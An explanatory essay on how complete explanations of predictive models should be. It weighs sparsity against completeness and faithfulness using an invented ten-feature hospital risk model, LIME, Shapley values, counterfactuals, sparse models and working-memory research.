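# How much an explanation of a model's output should include: sparsity, completeness and the case of medical decision support

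## What a model explanation is, and what makes it sparse or complete

A predictive model is a computer program that uses facts about a case to estimate something not yet known. Banks use such models to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and hospitals to estimate which patients are about to get worse. Developers usually build them by machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until its estimates fit the recorded outcomes of past cases. Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors and nurses predictions or recommendations about a patient.

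A feature is an input that a model uses. In a hospital model, the features might be a patient's age, pulse and blood results. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) worked with a music recommender whose features included a song's tempo, energy and key.

Some models are small enough to read from end to end, but many are not. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet, a popular image classifier, has about 50 million learned numbers and carries out about 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture. A person who wants to know why it answered "bird" needs an explanation shorter than the calculation itself. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation broadly as the information that passes from the model to the user. A global explanation describes the whole model.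 A local explanation describes a single output, and is the kind a clinician mostly sees when looking at one patient's score.

### One patient, ten contributions

In this invented example, a model estimates the risk that a hospital patient will deteriorate. It starts from a baseline, its output for a reference patient with average readings, and adds or subtracts an amount for each of ten features. The baseline is −3.0 in log-odds, or a probability of about 5%. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Log-odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and negative log-odds mean a lower probability. On this scale the model can add contributions to the baseline, and the total L converts to a probability by the formula 1/(1 + e^−L).

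| Feature | Contribution (log-odds) | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −3.0 | 5% |
| Respiratory rate | +0.9 | 11% |
| Lactate (rises when tissues lack oxygen) | +0.7 | 20% |
| Oxygen saturation | +0.5 | 29% |
| Age | +0.4 | 38% |
| Number of blood tests ordered | +0.4 | 48% |
| Blood pressure | −0.4 | 38% |
| Heart rate | +0.3 | 45% |
| Creatinine (a measure of kidney function) | +0.2 | 50% |
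| White cell count | +0.2 | 55% |
| Temperature | −0.2 | 50% |

The ten contributions sum to +3.0, which cancels the baseline and leaves log-odds of 0, a risk of 50%. Reordering the lines would change the percentages in the right-hand column but not the log-odds contributions. Respiratory rate, for example, adds six percentage points when it comes first and would add 21 if it came last.

The number of blood tests is the only input in the table that isn't a physical sign of illness. Doctors order more tests when they are worried about a patient, and a model can use the count as an indicator of that worry. The table as a whole describes how the model calculates its score, not the patient's illness. A drug that slowed the patient's breathing would lower the score but might well make the patient worse.

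### Three ways to explain the same score

The table is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications that propose ways of scoring explanations and found that feature attributions were the most extensively studied type.

An explanation can also be a rule. Suppose the software alerts the ward whenever the risk reaches 40%. A rule for this patient might be "if breathing is fast, lactate is high and oxygen saturation is low, raise an alert." The rule matches the model's result for this patient, but it fails for a second patient with the same three readings and average values for everything else. The model puts that patient's risk at 29%, which is too low for an alert. Rules of this kind are simpler models that stand in for the original,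 and they can fail wherever the original uses inputs that they leave out.

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output. Had this patient's respiratory rate been average, the log-odds would have been −0.9 and the risk 29%, too low for an alert. An average lactate alone would have brought the risk down to 33%, and an average oxygen saturation alone would have brought it to 38%. Each of these statements is true and explains the alert by a single change, but a reader who sees only one of them learns nothing about the other two.

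### Sparsity, brevity, completeness and faithfulness

Sparsity is how few items an explanation contains, whether the items are features, rule conditions or changes. The full table has ten items and the counterfactual has one. Counting treats every item alike, so some researchers use a measure that accounts for the size of each contribution. They convert the contributions to shares of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs, and compute the entropy of the shares, which is higher when the shares are more even. Subhash and colleagues include this measure in their survey. In the invented case, the shares run from 21% for respiratory rate down to 5%, and the entropy is about 2.18, roughly what nine equal contributions would give. The model's output therefore depends on many features, and a three-line explanation of it is a truncated explanation, meaning one that is sparse only because someone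 has cut it.

An explanation is brief if there is little to read. Brevity and sparsity often go together, but an explanation can have one without the other. A 150-word paragraph on respiratory rate alone is sparse but long-winded, while a small bar chart can show all ten contributions at a glance.

Completeness is how much the explanation covers of what the model used to reach its output. Faithfulness, which other authors call fidelity or soundness, is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed. Kulesza and colleagues borrowed the terms "completeness" and "soundness" from formal logic and described them as "the whole truth" and "nothing but the truth". In their examples, an explanation loses soundness, as the rule above did, if it presents a set of rules when the system really adds up weighted features, and it loses completeness if it includes only part of the system's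 reasoning.

Suppose we cut the table to its three largest lines, respiratory rate, lactate and oxygen saturation, and leave their values unchanged. The result is short, and it is faithful because every number in it is correct. How complete it is depends on the measure. It includes three of the ten features and exactly half of the total push, again ignoring signs. Subhash and colleagues describe two further tests that use the model's output. One keeps the listed features and resets all others to their baseline values, which gives a risk of 29%, 21 points short. The other resets the listed features and keeps the rest, and the risk drops to 11%. The three features therefore matter a great deal, but they are not enough to account for the alert, because 29% is below the threshold.

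All ten lines together are complete and faithful, but long. An explanation can also be complete but false. If it gave every feature a contribution of +0.3, it would cover all ten features and add up to the correct total of +3.0, but nine of the ten numbers would be wrong. It would also show the patient's blood pressure as raising the predicted risk, when blood pressure actually lowered the model's prediction.

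Whether a shortened list of factors misleads readers depends partly on its heading. "The three largest of ten factors" is accurate, but if the heading is "Why this patient is at risk", readers may take the three factors for the whole explanation. Gilpin and colleagues hold that it is unethical to use a simplified description to increase people's trust if they cannot understand its limitations.

An explanation can be both short and complete when the model itself uses few features. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) gives the sparse linear model as the standard case. Its prediction is the sum of a few feature values, each multiplied by a coefficient, and people understand what the features mean. If the hospital model had used only respiratory rate, lactate and oxygen saturation, a three-line explanation would have been complete.

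An explanation that must agree with a model on every possible input can be no simpler than the simplest model that computes the same function. *Explainable Deep Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a survey of methods, makes the slightly too strong claim that it can be no simpler than the model itself. Two networks of very different size can compute the same function, so an unnecessarily large network could have a shorter equivalent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) takes this possibility into account when it lists, among the standard requirements for attribution methods, that such networks receive identical attributions. A local explanation partly avoids the limit because it has to account for only one patient.

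### Other meanings of "completeness"

Authors use the word in several senses, and the ten-line table passes some of their tests and fails others.

Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, call an explanation complete if it gives enough information to compute the output for a given input. The ten lines and the baseline are enough to compute the output for this patient but not for the next one, because the table doesn't show how much a different lactate level would contribute.

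Gilpin and colleagues consider an explanation more complete when it is more accurate and lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. By that standard, a neural network always has a perfectly complete explanation, the full list of its parameters and operations, but nobody could read it. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) uses "completeness" in a related sense, to mean how well an explanation generalises, for instance from one patient to a similar one.

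The narrowest sense is mathematical. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced a method called integrated gradients, which attributes a network's output to its inputs by accumulating the network's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from a baseline to the actual case. The method satisfies an axiom named completeness: the attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. In symbols, with x for the patient, x′ for the baseline patient, f for the model and φᵢ for the contribution of feature i:

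φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ₁₀ = f(x) − f(x′)

In the invented case, this is 3.0 = 0 − (−3.0). The axiom is useful because it guarantees that no part of the score is left out. But it applies only to the total, so the false list with +0.3 on every line also satisfies it.

Dembinsky and colleagues instead treat completeness as part of fidelity. They grant that the two ideas differ, but argue that an explanation that omits key features misrepresents the model as surely as one that includes wrong ones, and that the two faults are hard to measure separately. The distinction is still worth keeping when deciding how long an explanation should be, because adding lines can fix an omission but not a wrong number.

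In what follows, completeness has the sense closest to that of Kulesza and colleagues: how much of what the model used the explanation covers.

### A harmonized list of properties

Other terms have the same problem as completeness. Subhash and colleagues found that researchers used the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. They collected mathematical definitions of these terms, starting with five years of papers from two large machine learning conferences, then rewrote the definitions in a single notation and sorted nearly all of them into four groups.

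- **Robustness**, or sensitivity, is how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Age and the number of blood tests tie at +0.4, so a list of the four largest upward contributions could swap one for the other after a trivial change in a reading.
- **Faithfulness**, or fidelity, is how well the explanation captures the model's actual decision process. The definitions here divide into checks for false positives (features listed that did not matter) and false negatives (features that mattered and are missing). A truncated explanation risks the second fault.
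- **Complexity**, or compactness, is the mental effort that an explanation demands.
- **Homogeneity** is whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people. Three lines might account for most of the score in young patients with one acute problem and for much less of it in old patients with many mild ones.

Completeness in the mathematical sense appears on this list as a strict form of faithfulness, and sparsity comes under complexity. The list's compilers acknowledge that they define complexity by the reader's effort, while the available formulas measure size. These formulas cannot show that ten lines tire a reader more than three. The compilers also set apart a group of properties that only studies with people can truly measure, such as how far an explanation encourages appropriate reliance on the model.

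They leave out plausibility, meaning agreement with what a human expert would expect. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), written by scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, includes it as one of four criteria for explanations in medical devices, alongside consistency, fidelity and usefulness. A doctor might find the line for blood tests implausible as a cause of deterioration, and an explanation tuned to look plausible would drop it. Yet the line correctly reports what the model did, and it may be the most valuable one in the table for anyone checking whether the model has learned medicine or has learned to copy the staff's suspicions. The case for the narrower list is stronger on this point, because when a faithful explanation is implausible, the fault it exposes is in the model.

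### Three lines, ten lines, or something else

Mucsányi and colleagues note that people seldom list every cause when they explain something, and instead pick one or two relevant ones. This habit is a large part of the argument for short explanations. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of social science research, reports three principles for systems that explain themselves: be sound, be complete, and don't overwhelm. A designer can follow all three when a model has three features, but with ten, being complete begins to conflict with not overwhelming the reader. How much weight each of these two principles deserves may depend on the reader's purpose.

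A nurse deciding whom to see first may need only three of these ten lines. Someone auditing the model would need all ten if the line that matters is the number of blood tests, which a top-three list leaves out. Some readers need information that no version of the list contains, such as how often patients scored at 50% deteriorate, whether the lactate result is six hours old, or how a symptom that nobody entered would have affected the score.

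## How explanations are shortened, and what is lost

Developers can produce a short explanation in two ways. They can build a sparse model, which uses only a few features, so a short explanation may cover everything the model did. Or they can build a dense model, which uses many features, and shorten the explanation afterwards. Shortening always leaves out part of how the model reached its score, although that part may be small. The two kinds of explanation can look identical on a screen, with three factors and a number beside each.

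Developers can shorten an explanation afterwards by fitting a small model around a single case, cutting short a ranked list of contributions, or searching for a counterfactual that changes few inputs.

### Fitting a small model around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which explains one output of a complex model by fitting a simple model to its behaviour nearby. The method needs no access to the inside of the complex model. It makes thousands of altered copies of the case, each with some features switched off, and records the model's output for every copy. In a text, switching a feature off means deleting a word. For the invented hospital patient, it could mean replacing a reading with the average. LIME then fits a linear model to the recorded outputs and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original:

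explanation of x = the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, g is a candidate explanation and x is the case being explained. L is the local error, the sum of squared differences between f and g over the altered copies of x, each weighted by its closeness to x (πₓ in the formula). Ω is a penalty for the explanation's complexity. For texts and images, Ribeiro and colleagues set this penalty to zero if the explanation has at most K features and to infinity if it has more. With K set to ten, the explanation can't include an eleventh feature, no matter how much that feature would reduce the error.

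Trying every possible set of K features would take too long, so LIME instead selects features with the lasso, a regression technique that penalises the total size of the weights, setting many of them to exactly zero. It then recalculates the remaining weights by ordinary least squares, without the penalty.

The formula does not determine K. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that K could depend on how much a user can handle or vary from case to case, but they kept it constant, at ten in their simulations and six in one of their studies with people.

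The cap removes features and can also distort the weights of those that remain. Many of the altered copies have several features switched off together, so a remaining feature's weight may include part of the effect of one that the cap excluded. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the case, a linear explanation of any length will be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that software can estimate the error from the altered copies and show it to the user.

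"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, tested whether the method finds the right features. The test used models trained to use at most ten features for any one product review, so the correct features were known. LIME, also limited to ten, recovered more than 90% of them on average. This is good evidence that LIME can find the features of a sparse model. It doesn't show how much a ten-item list misses when a model uses hundreds of features, because the list was always long enough in this test.

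A short list can still expose a large fault. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that was 94% accurate at telling whether online posts were about Christianity or atheism. In one explanation, the words that mattered included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

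### Keeping the largest Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among the members of a team. To apply them to a prediction, one imagines the features joining the model one at a time and notes how far the output moves as each joins. A feature's Shapley value is the average of its movements over every possible order. In symbols:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

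F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every group S that excludes feature i. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change in output when i is added to S. With ten features, the sum for each feature covers 512 groups. The calculation is easy for the invented patient because the contributions add up in log-odds. Each feature's contribution is the same in every order, so with the average patient as the starting point, the Shapley values are the ten numbers in the table.

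Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built a method called SHAP on this formula and showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. Local accuracy, the most relevant here, requires the contributions to account for the whole output, like the completeness axiom of integrated gradients. The other two are that an absent feature gets zero, and that a feature's value does not fall if the model changes so that the feature matters more. The proof applies to the full list of values. If a screen shows only the k largest, they no longer have local accuracy.

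The three largest contributions to the invented patient's score sum to +2.1, half of the total absolute contribution of 4.2. On their own, they give the 29% risk worked out earlier, while the software displays 50%. Of the seven omitted contributions, five together raise the log-odds by 1.5, and the other two together lower them by 0.6.

One of the missing lines is blood pressure, at −0.4. It lowers the patient's score, but a nurse who reads only the three alarming factors cannot tell that anything did. Another missing line is the number of blood tests, at +0.4, which the model uses as an indicator of the staff's own suspicion. A doctor who ordered the tests out of worry and then sees a risk of 50% may take the score as independent confirmation, although the same patient would have scored 40% with an average number of tests.

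Adding factors to the list doesn't always bring the implied risk closer to the true score. A list of the five largest factors implies a risk of 48%, which is nearly right, but adding blood pressure as the sixth takes the figure back down to 38%. Blood pressure ties with age and blood tests as the fourth-largest factor, so a list of four may or may not include it. Software that ranks only the factors that raise the risk will never list it.

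One simple fix is to add a fourth line, "seven other factors, +0.9 in total", so that the numbers add up and readers can see that some factors were left out. Splitting this line in two, one for the +1.5 and one for the −0.6, would also show that some of the evidence was reassuring, but neither version would mention the blood tests.

The features with the largest Shapley values may not be the ones that matter most. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines a feature as relevant if it belongs to some smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. It proves that in some cases an irrelevant feature has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one, and that in others a relevant feature has a value of zero. A list of the top three features could therefore include an irrelevant feature and omit a relevant one, even if every Shapley value was calculated exactly.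 The proofs do not establish how common such cases are in hospital models.

### Counterfactuals with few changes

A counterfactual is short if it changes few features. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, search for an altered case x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output they want, d is the distance from the real case, and λ is a weight that the search raises until the output is close enough to the target. They measure distance by adding up the absolute changes in the features, each divided by how much that feature typically varies across the data.

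Measuring distance by absolute changes keeps the list short. If the distance used squared changes, small changes would add almost nothing to it, so the smallest distance would come from spreading the changes over many features. With absolute changes, the distance tends to be smallest when only one feature changes, the one that affects the output most per unit of distance. Wachter and colleagues showed this with a model that predicts law students' first-year grades. To bring one student's above-average prediction down to average, the solution using squared distance lowered both the entrance exam score, from 39 to 34, and the earlier grade average, from 3.1 to 3.0. The solution using absolute distance lowered only the exam score. In a diabetes model with eight inputs, two of the three examples they printed changed only the patient's insulin level, and the third changed insulin and glucose.

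Other researchers count the changes directly. *FCx* (2026) counts the features whose values differ between the real and altered cases, and minimises that number. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) divides the same count by the total number of features, so changing one feature out of ten scores 0.1. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), which introduced the DiCE method, scales its measure so that fewer changes score higher. *NICE* (2021) reports the criticism that such a count is a very rough measure of distance. For example, lowering a patient's breathing rate by one breath a minute and halving the rate each count as one change.

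An explanation that changes few features can still make little sense. In *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran DiCE on a model that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime. For one man, DiCE changed only his number of juvenile crimes, but raised it from one to five to get a prediction that he would not reoffend. Their own method instead lowered his number of prior crimes from two to one.

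A short counterfactual omits the attributes it leaves unchanged. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race as well as their exam score, while those for white students changed only the exam score. A white student who read one of these explanations could not tell from it that the model used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that an unchanged attribute may still have mattered to the decision, and suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

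Listing several single features that would each cancel the alert if they were average might not be enough to explain the hospital patient's alert. Resetting the number of blood tests to the average would leave the risk at 40.1%, still just high enough for an alert, so the list would omit that feature.

### Models that are short to begin with

The alternative is to limit the model itself. In linear regression, the problem is to find coefficients β that minimise

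‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖², subject to ‖β‖₀ ≤ γ

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second keeps the coefficients from growing too large. ‖β‖₀ is the number of coefficients that aren't zero, so the condition allows at most γ features. The problem is difficult because there are so many combinations of features. Just 30 candidate features have more than a billion subsets. Vidal and Ferry report in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) that researchers have nevertheless found the provably best sparse models for problems with hundreds to a few thousand features, and that a method designed for graphics processors now handles up to 100,000.

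An integer risk score also requires every coefficient to be a small whole number, so that a doctor can add up the points without a computer. Hospitals use one called 2HELPS2B to estimate the risk of seizures in patients whose brain activity is being recorded by electroencephalography (EEG). Its developers used a fitting method that limits the number of terms. The name is a mnemonic for the six items in the score.

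| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 cycles per second | 1 |
| Isolated epileptiform discharges (brief spikes typical of epilepsy) | 1 |
| Any of three particular patterns known to accompany seizures | 1 |
| Extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of a pattern | 1 |
| A previous seizure | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges that may themselves be seizure activity | 2 |

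A score of 0 means a risk of about 5%, and scores of 1 to 5 mean 12%, 27%, 50%, 73% and 88%. At 6 or more the risk is at least 95%. The formula is 1/(1 + e^(3 − score)), so the log-odds start at −3, as in the invented hospital model, and rise by 1 with each point.

Lundberg and Lee write, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself." A patient who has had a previous seizure and whose EEG shows brief rhythmic discharges, but who has none of the other items, scores 3 and has a 50% risk. An explanation with two lines, "previous seizure, 1 point" and "brief rhythmic discharges, 2 points", accounts for the entire score, because the other four items contributed nothing. For the invented patient, whose risk was also 50%, a list of three lines accounted for only 29%.

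The two lines fully explain how the score was calculated, but not why the person who read the EEG decided that it showed brief rhythmic discharges. They also omit anything about the patient that the developers left out of the model.

### Rudin's argument and the cost in accuracy

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, one of Sun's co-authors, is the best-known advocate of such models. She argues that when the stakes are high, developers should build models people can understand directly, instead of complicated ones that have to be explained afterwards.

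Rudin's central argument is that a separate explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because it could then replace the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which cases those are. It may also match the model for the wrong reasons. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so a stand-in model could imitate COMPAS quite well by using race, even if COMPAS never did.

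She adds that people often have to combine a score with information the model lacks, and they can do this sensibly only if they know what the model already includes. A neurologist can see at once that 2HELPS2B does not use blood results. She also says that long models need more data entry. COMPAS has more than 130 inputs, and if staff entered 1% of them incorrectly, about 73% of the forms would contain at least one error.

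The central point is more convincing against LIME and simple rules, which are stand-in models, than against a full list of ten contributions. The full list is a true statement about one patient's score and could not replace the model. But when someone cuts the list to three lines, Rudin's complaint that an explanation can omit too much to make sense applies again.

Rudin calls the idea of a *necessary* trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly when the data come in tables of meaningful features. Her view counters the common objection that a sparse model may predict less accurately and that patients will be harmed as a result. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed set of data. Understanding the models improved performance more, because it helped the team find and correct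 errors in the data.

*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost when a model is made sparser. It compares models on ten datasets, six of them medical. A generalised additive model, or GAM, adds up one contribution per feature, like the invented hospital model, but it can use any curve to turn a feature's value into a contribution. Accuracy here is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A dense GAM averaged 86.6% and a sparser version 86.2%. Boosted trees and random forests, which can also use combinations of features, averaged 86.6% and 85.5%.

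The simpler models did clearly worse in at least one case, which the average hides. In predicting deaths in intensive care on one of the datasets, the random forest reached 86.0%, the dense GAM 83.4% and the sparser GAM 83.3%. Nearly all of this loss came from adding up features separately rather than from using fewer of them.

More recent work also suggests that sparsity often reduces accuracy only slightly, but that the loss has to be measured each time. Sun and colleagues trained models so that one or two features were enough to explain each decision, and in most of their tests accuracy barely changed. When they also excluded age and sex from the explanations, accuracy in predicting reoffending fell from 68% to 65%. Vidal and Ferry emphasise that many different models often predict almost equally well (the Rashomon effect), so developers can frequently choose a simple one without losing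 accuracy. They also report that exact methods have found sparse models that are more accurate than those from the lasso. Approximate fitting may therefore have caused some of the accuracy loss that people have blamed on sparsity.

Hospital data pose a further problem because many values are missing. A common solution is to fill the gaps several times with plausible guesses and train a model on each completed dataset, but the resulting collection of models is not sparse. *Interpretable Generalized Additive Models for Datasets with Missing Values* (2024) proposes a GAM that handles missing values directly and has few non-zero coefficients.

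The case for sparse models is much weaker for medical images, because no short list of pixels would be enough to diagnose anything. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023), a philosophical study of medical machine learning, defends interpretable models but concludes that very simple ones may not be feasible. Grote is more hopeful about designs that combine a neural network with parts that people can understand, such as a system for reading mammograms that imitates how radiologists compare cases. He also discusses the view that accuracy matters more than explanation, since doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody understands. He replies that evidence about a model's performance carries over less well to new settings than evidence about a drug. For instance, some models for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays had relied on text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders.

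### The trade-off in symbols

Let φ be the full list of contributions and e a shortened list with at most k non-zero entries. The smallest possible squared error is

E(k) = min Σ (φᵢ − eᵢ)², subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ k

The best solution keeps the k largest contributions unchanged and sets the others to zero, so E(k) is the sum of the squares of the omitted contributions. For the invented patient, the squares of all ten contributions add up to 2.24 and those of the seven omitted ones to 0.69, so a three-line list leaves out 31% of the total. By this measure, adding a line never makes the list worse, and the error reaches zero only when the list includes every non-zero contribution.

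The limit need not be a fixed number of lines. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, let the user set a weight for each desirable property and then compute the explanation that is best for that mixture. With only faithfulness and complexity in the mixture, their method minimises

λ_F ‖w − ∇f(x)‖² + λ_C ‖w‖₁

where w is the explanation and ∇f(x) is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the output changes with each feature. ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the explanation, and the two λs are the weights. Raising λ_C produces a shorter explanation, but it has a side effect. The solution moves every value towards zero by λ_C/(2λ_F) and removes those that would cross it. If we apply the same penalty to the invented patient's ten contributions, and choose weights that make this shift 0.4, the same three lines survive,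 but as +0.5, +0.3 and +0.1. The list is now incomplete and its numbers are also wrong. This is the shrinkage that LIME avoids when it recalculates the weights after the lasso.

Explicit weights at least make the compromise visible. Tadesse and colleagues compared their method with LIME and with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over nearby inputs. LIME and SmoothGrad each have a setting for the size of the neighbourhood they sample. For some of the mathematical functions in the experiments, changing this setting made the explanations both less faithful and less stable, although it might be expected to improve stability at the expense of faithfulness.

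Tadesse and colleagues state that faithfulness, robustness, smoothness and low complexity conflict unless the function is linear. Linearity removes the conflict between faithfulness and robustness because the gradient is the same everywhere. The conflict with sparsity remains, because a faithful explanation of a linear model with ten non-zero coefficients still has to include all ten.

Completeness and sparsity do not conflict when few contributions differ from zero. This is always the case in a sparse model, and it can also happen in a dense one. If a patient's lactate were high and the other nine readings were exactly average, a single line would completely explain the hospital model's score.

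The conflict can also disappear if the explanation only has to account for a yes-or-no decision. Sun and colleagues define two measures of how short such an explanation can be. SEV⁻ is the smallest number of features one must reset to typical values to reverse the decision. SEV⁺ starts from a typical case and is the smallest number of features one must set to the person's real values to produce the decision. On a German credit dataset, three kinds of model used up to 20 features, yet their average SEV⁺ was between 1.0 and 1.1 and their average SEV⁻ was below 2. On another credit dataset, the average SEV⁻ was about 4.

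The two measures can give very different answers. For the invented patient's alert, SEV⁻ is 1, because an average respiratory rate would have been enough to prevent it. SEV⁺ is 5, because starting from an average patient, the four largest upward contributions raise the risk to only 38%, and a fifth is needed to pass the 40% threshold. It is therefore true that the alert depended on the respiratory rate, but a list of findings sufficient to cause it needs five items.

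A short explanation of a dense model can be completely faithful about a decision but still omit part of the score, and a patient at 41% gets the same alert as one at 95%. Sun and colleagues also caution that excluding features such as age from explanations may obscure biases in the model.

A similar remainder appears when researchers study the inside of neural networks. A network's internal activity at a given moment is a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that describes this list as a combination of a few active units from a very large dictionary. Researchers train it to minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on active units, or they cap the number of active units, much like LIME's K. The reconstruction is never exact. When researchers substitute it for the real activity, the original network's predictions usually get worse, and how much worse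 is a measure of what the short description left out. Some researchers keep the difference between the real and reconstructed activity as a separate error term. Like the "seven other factors" line, this term makes the numbers add up without identifying what is missing.

### When features overlap

Features often carry some of the same information, and chance can then determine which of them ends up on a short list. Suppose the hospital also measured the acidity of the blood, which tends to rise with lactate. One model might use lactate alone, with a contribution of +0.7. Another, just as accurate, might use both measurements, with a contribution of +0.35 each. Lactate is second on the first model's list. Neither measurement reaches the top three on the second model's list, although together they have the same influence as lactate does in the first model. Listing both on a single line, at +0.7,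 would solve the problem, but somebody has to decide which features belong together.

The same thing can happen with a single model, depending on how one calculates the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define them using the model's average output given the known features. If acidity followed lactate perfectly, knowing either would be as good as knowing both, and the formula would divide the +0.7 equally between them even if the model used only lactate. Many programs assume for simplicity that features are independent, in which case acidity gets zero and lactate gets the full +0.7.

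Sparse models have the same problem, because training selects which features to leave out. If two features are nearly interchangeable, a model with a limited number of terms will usually include only one, and it might have included the other if it had been trained on a slightly different sample of patients. The resulting explanation describes the model correctly, but it gives no reason to think the excluded feature is unimportant.

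### Patterns that sparse models miss

Chang and colleagues studied this problem by training two versions of the same kind of GAM. Training for the dense version cycles through the features, so each can account for some of the remaining error. Training for the sparse version always updates whichever feature reduces the error most, so a weaker feature that overlaps with a stronger one ends up with little or no influence.

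Chang and colleagues compared sparse and dense models on records of criminal defendants in Florida and on American census data. The dense models showed clear effects of race and sex, while in the sparse models these effects were tiny or absent. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot easily tell which version is closer to the real causes. They worry that a sparse model may have absorbed the effect of race through a correlated feature, such as a postal code, so that an auditor who looks at its short list of features sees no sign of bias.

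The sparse models also did worse for some small groups. On the Florida data, the sparse model's prediction error (measured by a standard penalty for confident mistakes) was 0.5% higher than the dense model's overall, but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. However, there were only 31 Asian defendants, and the sparse model did slightly better than the dense one for the 11 Native American defendants. The census data are stronger evidence because the groups are larger. The sparse model's error on those data was 5.3% higher overall and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other". A feature that matters only to a few hundred people in 32,561 adds little to average accuracy, so a method that favours the most useful features tends to leave it out.

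Chang and colleagues also report that some GAMs missed patterns in intensive care records. The risk of death dipped at systolic blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, probably because doctors treat patients more aggressively once their pressure crosses those thresholds. The tree-based GAMs reproduced the dips, but two other kinds did not. This is limited evidence against sparsity, because the models that failed favour smooth or flat curves. The researchers also generated artificial outcomes from known curves to test how well each model recovered them. The sparse tree-based model scored an average of 23 out of 100, compared with 38 for the dense one, but another method that also concentrates on few features had the highest score, 54.

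In the same records, the risk fell abruptly at a value of exactly 332 on a measure of how well the lungs transfer oxygen. Staff had seldom taken this measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled in the missing values with the average, which was 332. A recorded value of 332 therefore often meant that nobody had been worried enough to take the measurement. Lactate could work in the same way in the invented hospital. A model limited to respiratory rate, lactate and oxygen saturation would have no line for the number of blood tests, and its three-line explanation would be complete. But if doctors measure lactate mainly in patients they are worried about, and the software fills in an average value for everyone else, the score would still partly reflect the staff's suspicion, which the explanation would list under "lactate".

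## Whether readers understand more or less when shown more

A common argument for short explanations is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, so a list of ten factors should be harder to follow than a list of three. People who make this argument usually put the limit at seven or four items. Both numbers come from experiments on tasks quite unlike reading an explanation.

### Memory limits and lists that stay on the screen

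The number seven comes from Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956), which discussed two kinds of task. In one, people heard a single tone and identified it from a known set. In the other, they took in a short series of items and repeated it immediately. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, people could tell apart about six or seven categories in the first task and recall about as many chunks in the second. A chunk is a group of items that someone remembers as a unit. For example, the nine letters CIAFBINSA form only three chunks for anyone who notices the names of the American agencies. Miller suspected that the recurring sevens were "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence" and did not claim to have found a general law.

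Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed a wide range of later data and put the limit at three to five chunks. He added that such limits are useful only if researchers can describe the conditions in which they appear. Two such conditions are the type of item and whether people can silently rehearse. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* reports that people can hold about eight digits, six concrete words or four to five colours, but only one or two shaded cubes. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (2026), people who were prevented from rehearsing recalled about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a well-learned pair.

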